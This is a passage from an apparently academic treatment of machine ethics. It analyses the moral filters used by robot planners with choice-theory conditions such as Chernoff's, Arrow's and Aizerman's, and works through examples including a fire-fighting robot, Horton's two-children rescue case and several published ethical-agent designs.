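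| Non-emptiness and Arrow imply Aizerman | If S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X and X is not empty, then S(X) ∩ Y = S(X) ≠ ∅, so S(Y) = S(X). |
| Non-emptiness and Arrow imply expansion | Let p be in S(X) and S(Y). Some plan in S(X ∪ Y) belongs to X, say. By Arrow, S(X) = S(X ∪ Y) ∩ X, so p is in S(X ∪ Y). |
| Arrow implies Sen | Arrow implies Chernoff, so the nested wording is enough. If X ⊆ Y and S(X) and S(Y) share a plan, then S(X) = S(Y) ∩ X ⊆ S(Y). |
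| Chernoff and Sen imply Arrow | Let Y ⊆ X and S(X) ∩ Y ≠ ∅. By Chernoff, S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(Y), so S(X) and S(Y) share a plan. By Sen, S(Y) ⊆ S(X). |

Non-emptiness is needed wherever the table mentions it. Suppose a filter permits neither plan on the menu {a, b} but permits each plan when it is the only option. The filter satisfies Arrow's condition, which applies only when some plan is permissible on the larger menu. It violates Aizerman's condition because removing the impermissible plan b makes plan a permissible.

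The names of these conditions vary between sources. Lindström calls Arrow's condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", as do Limarga and colleagues, but in the Archive of Formal Proofs that phrase refers to Chernoff's condition. Brandt and Harrenstein call Arrow's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

### The relation behind the verdicts

From here until the end of the theorems, assume that there are finitely many plans and that the filter always permits at least one. Say that q *beats* p if the filter rejects p when p and q are the only plans on the menu. Sen proved in 1971 that the following equation holds for some relation "beats" if and only if the filter meets Chernoff's condition and expansion:

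S(X) = {p ∈ X : no q ∈ X beats p}.

One half of the proof is routine. If the filter permits exactly the unbeaten plans, then removing plans can't make an unbeaten plan beaten, and a plan that is unbeaten in both X and Y is also unbeaten in X ∪ Y.

For the other half, suppose a filter meets both conditions. If p is permissible on X, Chernoff's condition makes it permissible on {p, q} for every other plan q in X, so nothing in X beats it. Conversely, if nothing in X beats p, then p is permissible on each of those pairs and, by expansion, on their union, which is X.

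The filter's verdicts on pairs therefore determine all its other verdicts. The fire robot has fifteen plans, which form 32,767 non-empty menus but only 105 pairs. If its filter meets Chernoff's condition and expansion, a designer can check its verdicts on all the menus by checking only the 105 pairs.

Expansion can fail even in a path-independent filter. An example is the earlier rule that permits the best two of the plans p, q and r, ranked in that order. It permits r on {p, r} and on {q, r}, but not on {p, q, r}. Neither p nor q excludes r in a pair, so no relation of this kind can explain why the filter rejects r on the full menu.

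The relation may still not be *transitive*. The delivery robot's filter permitted exactly the unbeaten routes, so it meets Chernoff's condition and expansion. But the canal beat the high street and the high street beat the school gate, while the canal did not beat the school gate. Adding Aizerman's condition makes the relation transitive. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. On {a, b, c}, the filter rejects b and c, so it must permit a. If the agent deletes b, Aizerman's condition keeps c impermissible on {a, c}, so a beats c.

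A transitive relation may still have gaps, where neither of two plans is better than the other but they are not equally good. Moulin considers gaps that arise from starting with several rankings and selecting the *Pareto optimal* options, those that cannot be improved on one ranking without a loss on another. The fire robot's separate rankings for people and for the building leave such a gap between evacuating and extinguishing.

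Arrow's condition closes the gaps. As Brandt and Harrenstein report, Arrow showed in 1959 that a filter meets it if and only if a complete ranking, possibly with ties, lies behind the choices. To see why the condition is enough, say that p is *at least as good as* q if p is permissible on {p, q}. Since the filter always permits something, this relation compares every pair of plans. To show that it is transitive, suppose that p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, and apply the filter to {p, q, r}:

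1. If r is permissible there, Arrow's condition says that the filter permits on {q, r} exactly the plans from that pair that it permits on {p, q, r}. It permits q on {q, r}, so q is permissible on {p, q, r} as well.
2. If q is permissible on {p, q, r}, the same argument with {p, q} shows that p is permissible there too.
3. Some plan is permissible on {p, q, r}, so in every case p is. By Chernoff's condition, p is then permissible on {p, r}, which means that p is at least as good as r.

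We can turn any complete ranking of finitely many plans into scores by giving tied plans the same number and better plans higher numbers. So a filter that meets Arrow's condition and always permits something permits the same plans as Utilitarianism for some choice of g. The scores need not measure welfare, but a designer who uses such a filter has accepted that a single scale always determines which plans are permissible.

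### Saving one child or two

A case by the philosopher Joe Horton challenges that assumption. As *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem* restates it, a collapsing building is about to crush two children. An observer can do nothing, let her arms be crushed to save one child, or let them be crushed to save both. *The Ethics of Giving* traces such cases to Derek Parfit, who in 1982 described a choice between doing nothing, making a great sacrifice to save one of a stranger's arms, and making the same sacrifice to save both.

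Horton finds it plausible that the observer may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. He also thinks it plausible that it would be wrong for her to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But if she could not save both, saving one would surely be permissible and heroic.

These are the verdicts of Gap, with *nothing* as a, *both* as b and *one* as c. They therefore meet Chernoff's condition, and with it the cut condition, but break Sen's and Arrow's. Doing nothing is permissible whether or not the observer can save both, while saving one is permissible only if she can't. Aizerman's condition also holds, because the filter rejects only *one*, and only when *both* is available, and deleting it leaves only plans that were already permissible.

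Expansion holds too, because *one* is permissible exactly when *both* is missing, and if *both* is missing from two menus, it is missing from the combined menu. So a transitive relation lies behind Horton's verdicts. Saving both beats saving one, and that is the only case where one plan beats another.

Horton thought his first two claims were in tension. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that an observer who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. That conclusion would discourage someone who dislikes one of the children from saving the other. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) identifies the principle behind it. Suppose your alternatives are A, B and C, where A and C are permissible and B is wrong. Under this principle, if you aren't going to do C, you ought to do A.

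If we read the conclusion as a verdict on the menu without C, this principle is an instance of Arrow's condition. Under this condition, a filter that permits A and C on {A, B, C} must permit only A on {A, B}. The debate about the all-or-nothing case is therefore partly about whether morality satisfies Arrow's condition.

Some cases support the principle. Suppose you may say something nice or say nothing, but may not say something nasty. Then if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. Pummer's counterexample has two buttons. One saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. It seems permissible to press neither button and wrong to press the one that lets the child lose a foot. The principle then implies that if you won't press the better button,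 you ought to let the hundred children die, which Pummer calls absurd.

His explanation uses a comparison that works like "beats". One act is *seriously morally better* than another if it is better in a way that requires a justification for doing the other, and no sufficient justification exists. Saving the foot as well is seriously better than saving only the hundred, because nothing justifies letting the child lose a foot, but saving only the hundred is not seriously better than doing nothing, because avoiding an agonising death justifies doing nothing. So doing nothing is permissible, and saving only the hundred becomes permissible once the better button is no longer an option. Saying something nasty is different because silence is seriously better than it.

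Pummer calls the permission to save one child *conditional*. An observer who could save both does wrong if she saves only one, even if she has decided against saving both. A robot's planner must therefore not delete *both* just because the robot will not carry it out, and then treat *one* as unconditionally permissible.

Jeff McMahan has suggested another description, on which saving one child is wrong but not impermissible, because it is better than doing nothing, which the observer may do. A filter based on this would permit all three plans on the full menu. But if the observer will lose her arms anyway, so that doing nothing is no longer an option, the reason for permitting *one* disappears, and only *both* is permissible. This filter would break Chernoff's condition, which is a more serious loss than giving up Arrow's alone.

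### Should a moral filter reflect a complete ranking?

The argument for a complete ranking assumes that a plan is permissible exactly when no available plan is morally better. If two plans are permissible on the same menu, neither is better than the other, so they are equally good. Anything better than one is then better than the other, so a larger menu should permit both or neither. This is Sen's condition in its nested wording. Together with Chernoff's condition, it implies Arrow's, and if every menu has at least one permissible plan, a complete ranking follows.

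Believers in *supererogation*, good acts that go beyond what duty requires, reject the first step. Saving both children is morally better than doing nothing, but doing nothing is also permissible. No scoring of the plans can reproduce Horton's verdicts. When all three plans are available, *nothing* and *both* are permissible, so they must have the same score, and *one*, which is forbidden, must score lower. But *one* would still score lower than *nothing* if the observer could not save both, and the filter would then forbid her to save a child. The argument applies to any score, including one that counts the lost arms.

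A defender of complete rankings could reject one of the verdicts instead. Horton holds that doing nothing is wrong for an observer who is willing to lose her arms to save one child, since she can't cite that sacrifice as her reason for not saving both. This gives her a complete ranking, with saving both first, saving one second and doing nothing last. But an observer who is unwilling to make the sacrifice is still permitted to do nothing, so the violation remains in her case as long as she is permitted to save one child when she can't save both.

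Pummer adds that, on Horton's view, nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of beneficence, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it and so was required to. He also finds it odd that, on this view, someone who was willing to help but held back acted wrongly, while a scrooge who was never willing did not. A filter based on Horton's view would need information about the agent's motives as well as the menu.

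The appeal to supererogation matters for artificial agents because their decisions can require sacrifices from other people. A robot's own arms are replaceable, so it should save both children if it can do so by losing them. But suppose an agent manages a client's savings and can keep them for her, donate them to a charity that will save one life, or donate the same amount to a charity that will save two. If the client may keep her money, but it shouldn't go to the charity that saves only one, Horton's problem arises again.

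The reply from incomparable values, which doesn't depend on sacrifice, is that two permissible plans need not be equally good even if neither is better than the other. In the fire, suppose evacuating first and breaking in to extinguish the fire were equally good. Extinguishing it through an open door is better than breaking in, so it would also have to be better than evacuating first. But sparing a door seems too minor to settle whether the robot should protect the employees or the building.

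Limarga and colleagues raise a related worry, that giving states a complete order of value isn't always intuitive, and they see avoiding this as an advantage of filters that use a list of harms. A designer can always impose an order by choosing weights. If injury and fire damage have equal weight and a broken door has a small one, the filter permits both evacuating and extinguishing when the door is open, but only evacuating when the robot would have to break it. The filter then meets Arrow's condition, but a minor harm, the broken door, settles the choice between protecting people and protecting a building.

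## What formalised ethical principles satisfy, alone and combined

Limarga and colleagues tested each of their five filters against the seven conditions they took from Lindström. In the table, "yes" means the filter meets the condition on every menu, and "no" means it fails on at least one.

| Condition | Utilitarianism | Hedonism | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
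| Non-emptiness | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Idempotence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cut | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aizerman | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Chernoff | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sen | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arrow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These results are proved from definitions, so a "no" does not show how often a filter fails. For example, No New Harm meets all seven conditions if the designer lists only one harm. If any plans avoid that harm, the filter permits those plans, and if none do, it permits every plan.

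The table is also more complete than the theorem it summarises, which lists no choice conditions for Hedonism. The missing entries follow from a property that the theorem does list, *Independence*, which requires

S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(Y) for any two menus X and Y.

Independence is Chernoff's condition without the restriction that Y be the smaller menu. Let P be the set of plans that the filter permits on at least one menu. Independence requires the filter to permit those plans on every menu where they appear, so the set of plans permitted on menu X is S(X) = X ∩ P. Each plan therefore gets the same verdict on every menu that contains it, and every condition except non-emptiness follows.

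Limarga and colleagues do not claim a representation result, which would be a list of properties that only one filter has, but their properties for Utilitarianism come close. *Maximal Welfare* requires that no plan on the menu be better than a permitted one, and *Aggregationism* requires that any plan at least as good as a permitted one also be permitted. A filter that rejects every plan satisfies both, but if we add non-emptiness, which requires that some plan be permitted, only Utilitarianism is left. By Maximal Welfare, the permitted plan is one of the best. Aggregationism then permits every other best plan, and Maximal Welfare excludes the rest.

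The three harm filters satisfy the same subset of the seven conditions, so a designer cannot use those conditions to choose between them. Limarga and colleagues distinguish the filters by properties drawn from ethics. For example, only No New Harm always gives the same verdict on two plans that bring about the same new facts.

### Why the harm filters fail Aizerman's condition

Limarga and colleagues discuss the harm filters' two failures, of non-emptiness and of Aizerman's condition, as separate observations, but dilemmas cause both.

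We first show that the harm filters meet Arrow's condition. Suppose a harm filter permits a plan o on X, and o is still on a smaller menu Y ⊆ X. If the filter permits p on Y, then h(p) ⊆ h(o), where h(p) is the set of relevant harms that p leaves. Since the filter permits o on X, h(o) ⊆ h(q) for every q in X. So h(p) ⊆ h(q) for every q in X, and the filter permits p on X too. By Chernoff's condition, the filter also permits on Y every plan in Y that it permits on X, so S(Y) = S(X) ∩ Y.

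The previous section showed that Arrow's condition implies Aizerman's wherever the filter permits something. A harm filter can therefore break Aizerman's condition only on menus where it produces a dilemma, meaning S(X) is empty. It breaks the condition on every such menu, because it approves any plan submitted alone.

Wilson (2020), in *Combining Two Choice Functions and Enforcing Natural Properties*, splits Aizerman's condition into the same two cases. He shows that a filter which permits only the options that are best on every one of several rankings meets the condition when it permits something, but may fail it when it permits nothing. The harm filters are of this kind, because each relevant harm gives a two-level ranking, with the plans that avoid the harm above those that don't.

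With both injury and fire damage listed as harms, Harm Avoidance permits nothing on the fire robot's full menu of fifteen plans. If the planner deletes the five plans that start with *extinguish*, all the remaining plans leave fire damage. The damage then counts as unavoidable, and the filter permits the five plans that start with *evacuate*. If the planner deletes those as well, the filter permits the five plans that start with *call*, which leave both harms. Of the 32,767 possible menus, 30,752 contain at least one plan that starts with *evacuate* and one that starts with *extinguish*, and all of these are dilemmas. The filter permits at least one plan on each of the other 2,015, so a program that keeps trying smaller menus until the filter approves a plan will eventually reach one of these menus.

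Limarga and colleagues explain the failure differently. They argue that their harm filters permit every plan that reduces harm, and that a larger menu may contain harm-reducing plans that a smaller one lacks. If "harm-reducing" means permissible, this can't be the reason, because Aizerman's condition applies only when the smaller menu keeps every plan permitted from the larger one. The explanation is more plausible if it refers to rejected plans that avoid some harm. The plans that start with *extinguish* avoid the fire damage, and without them the damage looks unavoidable. But this happens only when no plan in the larger menu is permissible, a condition Limarga and colleagues don't mention.

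The failure is a problem when the planner has deleted plans that the robot could still carry out. But if the stairs to the top floor collapse, the robot can't put out the fire, and the filter should start permitting evacuation.

A designer could enforce Aizerman's condition by making the filter reject more plans. Wilson describes the smallest such change for a filter that meets Chernoff's condition, and warns that it can be drastic. If the original filter permits nothing on the full menu, the new one permits nothing on any menu. The fire robot would then have no permissible plan even after the stairs collapsed.

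### Three ways to combine norms

Most designers want an agent to follow more than one norm. Wilson introduces the problem with two colleagues who are choosing a canteen. Jane would be happy with anywhere but Brookfield, and Ian doesn't want to walk far. We could suggest the canteens that suit both of them, or those that suit at least one, or we could let Ian choose among the canteens that Jane accepts. For two filters S₁ and S₂, these correspond to

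- **intersection**: S₁(X) ∩ S₂(X)
- **union**: S₁(X) ∪ S₂(X)
- **sequence**: S₂(S₁(X))

The next table shows which conditions still hold when two filters are combined. Each row assumes that both filters meet the condition in that row and Chernoff's condition, which all five of Limarga and colleagues' filters meet.

| Condition | Intersection | Union | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | can fail | kept | kept |
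| Idempotence | kept | kept | kept |
| Cut | kept | kept | can fail |
| Aizerman | can fail | kept | can fail |
| Chernoff | kept | kept | can fail |
| Sen | kept | can fail | kept |
| Arrow | kept | can fail | kept |

Wilson proves the entries for non-emptiness and Chernoff's condition, and also shows what happens to Aizerman's condition. The rest need only short arguments.

### Intersection: permitting what every norm permits

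Intersection keeps Chernoff's condition because a plan that both filters permit on X stays permissible under both on any smaller menu that contains it. It keeps Arrow's condition for a similar reason. If some plan in Y is permissible on X under both filters, then Arrow's condition applies to each of them, so

S₁(Y) ∩ S₂(Y) = (S₁(X) ∩ Y) ∩ (S₂(X) ∩ Y) = (S₁(X) ∩ S₂(X)) ∩ Y.

Harm Avoidance is the intersection of No New Harm and Remove Harm. In the fire example, each of the two depends on only one harm, so each satisfies all seven conditions. No New Harm permits the five plans that start with *evacuate*, and Remove Harm permits the five that start with *extinguish*. No plan is in both sets, so Harm Avoidance permits none and fails both non-emptiness and Aizerman's condition.

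We can divide every harm filter into smaller filters, one for each harm. None of these produces a dilemma on its own. All the dilemmas of harm filters therefore come from combining norms by intersection, and a designer who tests each norm separately will not find them.

The assumption about Chernoff's condition matters here because intersection can destroy cut when a filter violates that condition. The Switch filter from the previous section, which permits a and b on {a, b, c} but only c on {a, c}, meets cut. Intersecting it with a ranking that puts a first leaves only a permissible on {a, b, c}. If the agent then deletes the rejected option b, Switch permits only c and the ranking permits only a, so the combined filter no longer permits a, or anything else, and cut fails.

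Falling back on the union when the intersection is empty can violate Chernoff's condition. Wilson mentions this fallback for the case where no canteen suits both colleagues. Suppose one norm permits the plans that leave the most employees uninjured, another permits the plans that do the least damage to the building, and the menu is [evacuate], [evacuate, extinguish] and [extinguish]. The first two plans are tied for best for the employees. For the building, [extinguish] is best and [evacuate] is worst. No plan is best on both counts, so the fallback permits all three. If [extinguish] is removed from the menu, [evacuate, extinguish] is best on both counts, and [evacuate] becomes impermissible although its consequences haven't changed.

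### Union: permitting what any norm permits

In the same example, [evacuate] arguably should not have been permissible in the first place. It is no better for the employees than [evacuate, extinguish], and it lets the building burn. Union has this weakness in general, because a plan qualifies if one norm ranks it joint first, even if another plan ties with it on that norm and does better on all the others.

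Union has better formal properties. If the agent deletes only plans that both filters reject, neither filter loses any of its own permissible plans. Cut, Aizerman's condition, non-emptiness and Chernoff's condition therefore all carry over from the separate filters to the union.

Sen's and Arrow's conditions can fail, as we can see by adapting an example from Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*. Suppose the robot has three plans:

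- **a**: evacuate the whole building, then fight the fire
- **b**: evacuate the top floor, then fight the fire
- **c**: fight the fire at once

One norm ranks the plans a, b, c from best to worst for the sake of the employees, and the other ranks them c, b, a for the sake of the building. The union permits both plans on {a, b} and both on {b, c}, but only a and c when all three are available. Arrow's condition fails because a is permissible on both {a, b} and the full menu, so b should be impermissible on {a, b} as it is on the full menu. Sen's condition fails on the same two menus. Kretz and Puppe use the example to show that expansion also fails, since b is permissible against each alternative separately but not against both together.

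They also give a reason why a designer may have to accept union anyway. Suppose we want to combine several path-independent filters, each of which always permits something, and we impose three requirements:

1. Whether a plan is permissible on a menu depends only on which of the filters permit it on that menu.
2. If more of the filters permit the plan, this never counts against it.
3. If all the filters are identical, so is the result.

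Kretz and Puppe prove that, with at least three plans, a combination of filters is guaranteed to be path independent and never empty only if it is the union of some fixed group of the filters, which can include all of them. If the filters and their combination must instead all derive from comparisons between pairs of plans, the group has just one member, so a single norm determines which plans are permitted.

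Voting among norms does not avoid this. If three norms each permit a different plan, no plan has a majority. A lower fixed threshold guarantees a permissible plan only if it is very low. With fifteen plans and up to fifteen norms, each norm might permit a different plan, so the threshold must be one vote, which is equivalent to taking the union of the plans the norms permit.

*Approval voting* permits the plans that the largest number of norms permit, so it always permits at least one. It breaks the first requirement because the verdict on a plan depends on how many votes other plans get. Kretz and Puppe show that it also breaks Chernoff's condition. If three norms rank the plans x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, y, x, and each norm permits only its top-ranked plan, then each plan gets one vote and all three are permissible. Without z, two of the norms permit only y, so x becomes impermissible.

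### Sequence: applying norms in order

Giving one norm priority avoids both the empty results of intersection and the wasteful plans of union, but the result depends on which norm comes first.

In the fire example, Limarga and colleagues applied the safety measure first and the building measure second. They did not publish the reverse order, but we can work it out. Applying the building measure first leaves the five plans that start with *extinguish*, since the damage grows for as long as the fire burns. We can find the safest of these using the combined score, which penalised injuries and rewarded putting out the fire. Of the five, it permitted only [extinguish, evacuate] and [extinguish, evacuate, call]. All five put the fire out at the same moment and earn the same reward, so the two permissible plans must leave fewer people injured than the other three. The reverse order therefore selects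 those two plans.

| Order | Permitted plans |
|---|---|
| Safety, then building | [evacuate, extinguish], [evacuate, extinguish, call] |
| Building, then safety | [extinguish, evacuate], [extinguish, evacuate, call] |

The two orders have no plan in common. Wilson proves that, for filters that meet Chernoff's condition, the plans that survive both orders are exactly those in the intersection, which is empty here. He also considers taking the union of the two orders to treat the norms equally. In the fire example, this gives the same four plans as the combined score, without requiring an exchange rate between injuries and damage.

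Each order in this example meets all seven conditions. Applying two complete rankings in sequence is the same as applying one ranking in which the second norm breaks ties left by the first. Alphabetical order works the same way, with the second letter deciding between words that share the first.

Problems arise when the first filter has gaps. Recall the filter that permits the maximal plans, meaning those whose harms do not strictly include another plan's harms. Suppose the designer adds a second norm, that the robot should protect itself by spending as little time as possible in the heat:

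| Plan | Harms left | Minutes in the heat |
|---|---|---|
| *evacuate* | fire damage | 2 |
| *extinguish*, after unlocking the door | injury | 3 |
| *break in and extinguish* | injury, broken door | 1 |

From the full menu, the first filter permits *evacuate* and *extinguish*, and the second picks *evacuate*. The planner then deletes *extinguish* because the robot won't use it. The first filter now permits *evacuate* and *break in and extinguish*, because neither plan's harms include the other's. The second filter picks *break in and extinguish*, so the robot leaves the employees injured and breaks down a door it could have unlocked.

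So the sequence violates cut, although the maximal-plans filter and the ranking by heat each satisfy it. The guarded-route example had the same structure, with a rule about shielding followed by a preference for cheap routes. In both cases, running the whole sequence twice doesn't reveal the violation, because the sequence is still idempotent. Every surviving plan has passed each filter once, and by Chernoff's condition it passes each again.

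Cut is safe if the first filter meets Arrow's condition and the second meets cut. To prove this, write T(X) = S₂(S₁(X)) and suppose that T(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X. If T(X) is empty, no plan can lose its permission. Otherwise, Y contains a plan that S₁ permits on X, so Arrow's condition gives

S₁(Y) = S₁(X) ∩ Y.

This set lies between S₂(S₁(X)) and S₁(X). Cut for S₂ then implies that every plan in S₂(S₁(X)) is also in S₂(S₁(Y)), so T(X) ⊆ T(Y).

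By similar arguments, the sequence meets Chernoff's condition if S₂ does, and Arrow's condition if S₂ does. A designer can therefore put a harm filter or a complete ranking first without risking a violation of cut, but not the maximal-plans filter or a union of several norms. Wilson shows how unpredictable other first filters can be, using a pair of filters that each permit whatever comes top in at least one of two rankings. Each filter is therefore path independent, but their sequence breaks Aizerman's condition in one order and Chernoff's in the other.

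### How other machine-ethics designs compare

Most published designs for ethical agents were not written as choice functions, but many rank, veto or combine in the ways just described, so we can work out which conditions they meet.

**The deontic filter.** Baum and colleagues illustrate their filter with a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. Each moral principle ranks the options, with ties allowed, and permits the top-ranked ones. The principles are also ranked by importance, and an option is permissible if all the most important principles that apply permit it. For a fixed set of principles, the filter is an intersection of complete rankings, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the harm filters. It meets Arrow's condition but can violate non-emptiness and Aizerman's condition when two equally important principles disagree. Baum and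 colleagues mention a more permissive version in a footnote. That version is a union, which always permits something but can violate Sen's and Arrow's conditions.

Even idempotence can fail when this design is adapted to a planner that deletes plans. In Baum and colleagues' terminology, a principle has *grip* if it rules out at least one option, and less important principles don't count when a more important one has grip. They keep the set of options constant, so whether a principle has grip depends only on the situation. But suppose a program works this out again for each menu, and that in the fire example safety is more important than the building. On the full menu, safety has grip and leaves the five plans that start with *evacuate*. On a second pass, safety rules out none of these five, so it no longer has grip, and the building principle applies and leaves only two. The program should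 either record which principles had grip on the full menu or always apply the less important principle to the plans that remain, which turns the design into a sequence.

**ETHAN.** In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) survey implemented systems, including their own group's ETHAN, the reasoner for uncrewed aircraft described earlier. A planner sends ETHAN candidate plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. ETHAN then ranks the plans by an *ethical policy*, which Dennis and Fisher define as a finite set of principles completely ordered by gravity, with ties allowed.

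Minimising the number of violations can conflict with minimising their severity. One landing might damage both the aircraft and some property, while another harms a person but violates no other principle. The second landing has fewer violations, but its one violation is more severe. If severity always takes priority over number, or number over severity, every pair of plans is comparable and the filter meets all seven conditions. If a plan had to do better in both respects to count as preferable, some pairs, including these two landings, could not be ranked.

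**Logic-based planning.** In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues write an agent's values in a temporal logic, so a value can concern what happens during a plan as well as how it ends. They sort the values into levels of priority. Without levels, a robot that can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" would have no reason to favour the first.

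When values are ranked in levels, plans can be compared quantitatively or qualitatively. The quantitative comparison prefers the plan that satisfies more values at the highest level, and moves to the next level only if the counts are equal. This ranks all plans, so a filter that permits the best ones meets all seven conditions. The qualitative comparison looks at the first level where two plans satisfy different values, and prefers a plan if it satisfies all the values that the other does and more. This leaves some pairs of plans unranked. A filter that permits the maximal plans under this comparison always permits at least one plan and meets Chernoff's and Aizerman's conditions, but it can violate Sen's and Arrow's.

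The qualitative comparison also avoids the failure of cut in the example of the locked door. Suppose that avoiding each harm is a value at the top level, and avoiding the heat is a value at the next. *Evacuate* and *break in and extinguish* each satisfy a top-level value that the other does not. Grandi and colleagues treat such plans as incomparable, without considering the lower level. *Evacuate* therefore stays permissible when the planner deletes *extinguish*. In a sequence, by contrast, the second norm decides between any plans that the first permits, even when it permits them for different reasons. However, the qualitative comparison leaves more plans permissible, and the agent still has to choose among them.

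Grandi and colleagues also let the agent have desires, such as finishing a delivery on time, and insert them into the levels at a point they call the agent's *degree of morality*. At the lowest degree, the desires come before all the values. They suggest restricting the possible degrees so that a robot's goal can't override its safety values.

**Governors, consequence engines and GenEth.** The other systems in Dennis and Fisher's survey fit the same scheme. Ronald Arkin's group designed an *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons that vetoes any action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. From the remaining options, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting and release position most likely to succeed with the least collateral damage. If the veto on an action doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the later stage uses a complete ranking, the governor applies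 a fixed standard followed by a ranking and meets every condition except non-emptiness. It still meets Aizerman's condition when it vetoes everything on a menu, because it also vetoes everything on any subset of that menu.

Alan Winfield's group built *ethical consequence engines*, which simulate each option and add up weighted scores for the safety of people, the safety of the robot and progress towards the robot's goal. The engines select the option with the highest total, so they have the same form as Utilitarianism.

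GenEth learns from the judgements of ethicists how to compare two options at a time. It uses the differences between their scores on features such as privacy and patient safety. Thresholds on such differences can produce cycles. For example, suppose that the more private option wins if its privacy score is more than 2 points higher, and that the safer option wins otherwise:

| Option | Privacy | Safety |
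|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 3 |

Here b beats a and c beats b on safety, but a beats c on privacy. A filter that permits only unbeaten options would permit none of the three, and removing any one would make another permissible.

| Design | Form | Conditions that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic filter | best on every principle | non-emptiness, Aizerman |
| Deontic filter, permissive version | best on some principle | Sen, Arrow |
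| ETHAN, with a fixed priority between gravity and number | complete ranking | none |
| Logic-based planning, quantitative | complete ranking | none |
| Logic-based planning, qualitative, maximal plans | ranking with gaps | Sen, Arrow |
| Ethical governor | fixed standard, then a ranking | non-emptiness |
| Consequence engine | complete ranking | none |
| Pairwise thresholds, unbeaten options | possible cycles | non-emptiness, Aizerman; also Sen and Arrow if options can tie |

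An empty third column does not make a design morally better. A consequence engine with absurd weights meets all seven conditions.

These conditions also differ from the properties that researchers usually verify. Dennis and Fisher describe two kinds: that the program always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory, and that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios. We can check both by running the program on one menu at a time, but to check cut or Aizerman's condition, we have to compare its results on two menus. In the locked door example, the program applies both of its norms correctly on each menu, so we can find the fault only by comparing the results.

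### When outcomes are uncertain

Limarga and colleagues assume that the agent knows the outcome of each plan. They think later work must show that the results still hold under uncertainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also addresses uncertainty.

For the seven choice conditions, the proofs for Utilitarianism and Hedonism use only the fact that each plan has a score, and those for the harm filters use only the fact that each plan has a set of harms. Every "yes" in the first table therefore remains correct if we replace a plan's goodness with its expected goodness, or the harms it leaves with the harms it might leave, as long as a plan's expected goodness or possible harms do not depend on which other plans are on the menu.

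However, using probabilities makes dilemmas more common. Suppose a harm filter permits a plan only if no alternative makes any of the harms less likely. One plan carries a 1 per cent risk of injury and a 60 per cent risk of fire damage, and the other carries risks of 2 and 59 per cent. Each plan makes one harm less likely than the other plan does, so the filter permits neither. If the filter were based only on which harms were possible, it would permit both, because the same harms are possible under each plan.

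## Norms that depend on what else is available

Under Chernoff's condition, adding plans to a menu can never make a forbidden plan permissible. Some ordinary norms seem to violate this condition, and they provide the main objection to using choice theory's conditions as standards for moral filters. The best-known examples come from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

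### The last apple

A dinner guest can take an apple from the fruit basket or take nothing. If there is only one apple, she politely takes nothing, but if there are two, she takes one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote this example from Sen and point out that her choices violate most of the standard conditions, including Chernoff's and Arrow's, because she chooses apple 1 when apple 2 is also there but not when it is the only apple.

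Sen describes what the guest picks, whereas an ethical filter describes what she may do, and this difference affects which conditions fail. She picks apple 1 from the full menu and passes over apple 2. If we delete apple 2, she switches from apple 1 to nothing, so her picks violate both cut and Aizerman's condition.

The norm of politeness permits more than the options she picks. With two apples, she may take either or neither, so the norm rejects no plan. With one apple, she must take nothing, and removing the rejected option of taking the apple doesn't change that. If taking nothing is always an option, the norm meets all seven conditions except Chernoff's and Arrow's.

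Violating Chernoff's condition is still enough to make filtering in batches unreliable. Suppose a robot fetches fruit for its owner, and one processor filters the options of taking apple 1 or nothing, while another filters the options of taking apple 2 or nothing. Each menu has only one apple, so each processor rejects it as the last one. The robot returns without fruit, although it was allowed to take either apple.

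### The largest slice

Another of Sen's examples is a person who learned as a child never to pick the largest slice of cake. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, study a precise version of this rule. If one slice is larger than all the others, the chooser picks the second largest, and otherwise picks the slices tied for largest. Baigent and Gaertner characterise the rule completely, using only conditions on choices.

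Suppose a chooser offered a small, a medium and a large slice picks the medium one. If we remove the rejected large slice, the medium slice becomes the largest and the chooser switches to the small one. This violates cut, Chernoff's condition and Aizerman's condition.

Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, characterises a close variant for options ranked without ties. A choice function that returns at most one option always returns the second in some ranking, and nothing from a menu of one, if and only if it meets five conditions:

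1. It returns nothing from a menu with one option.
2. It returns something from every menu with two or more options.
3. Every menu with at least three options contains a reference option, different from the chosen one. As long as the reference option stays on the menu, deleting rejected options doesn't change the result.
4. An option that is chosen over y and over z in pairs is not chosen from the menu of all three.
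5. If x is not chosen from a menu, or from the pair of x and that menu's chosen option, then it is not chosen from any pair of x and another option on the menu.

The third condition is the outcast condition with one exception. A planner can safely delete any rejected slice except the largest, because the largest slice is the reference option. The fourth condition is nearly the opposite of expansion, which would require an option that is chosen over each of the other two in pairs to be chosen from all three.

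If we turn the rule into a filter that forbids only the largest slice, the filter also violates idempotence. The first pass permits the small and medium slices, and the second forbids the medium one because it is now the largest option.

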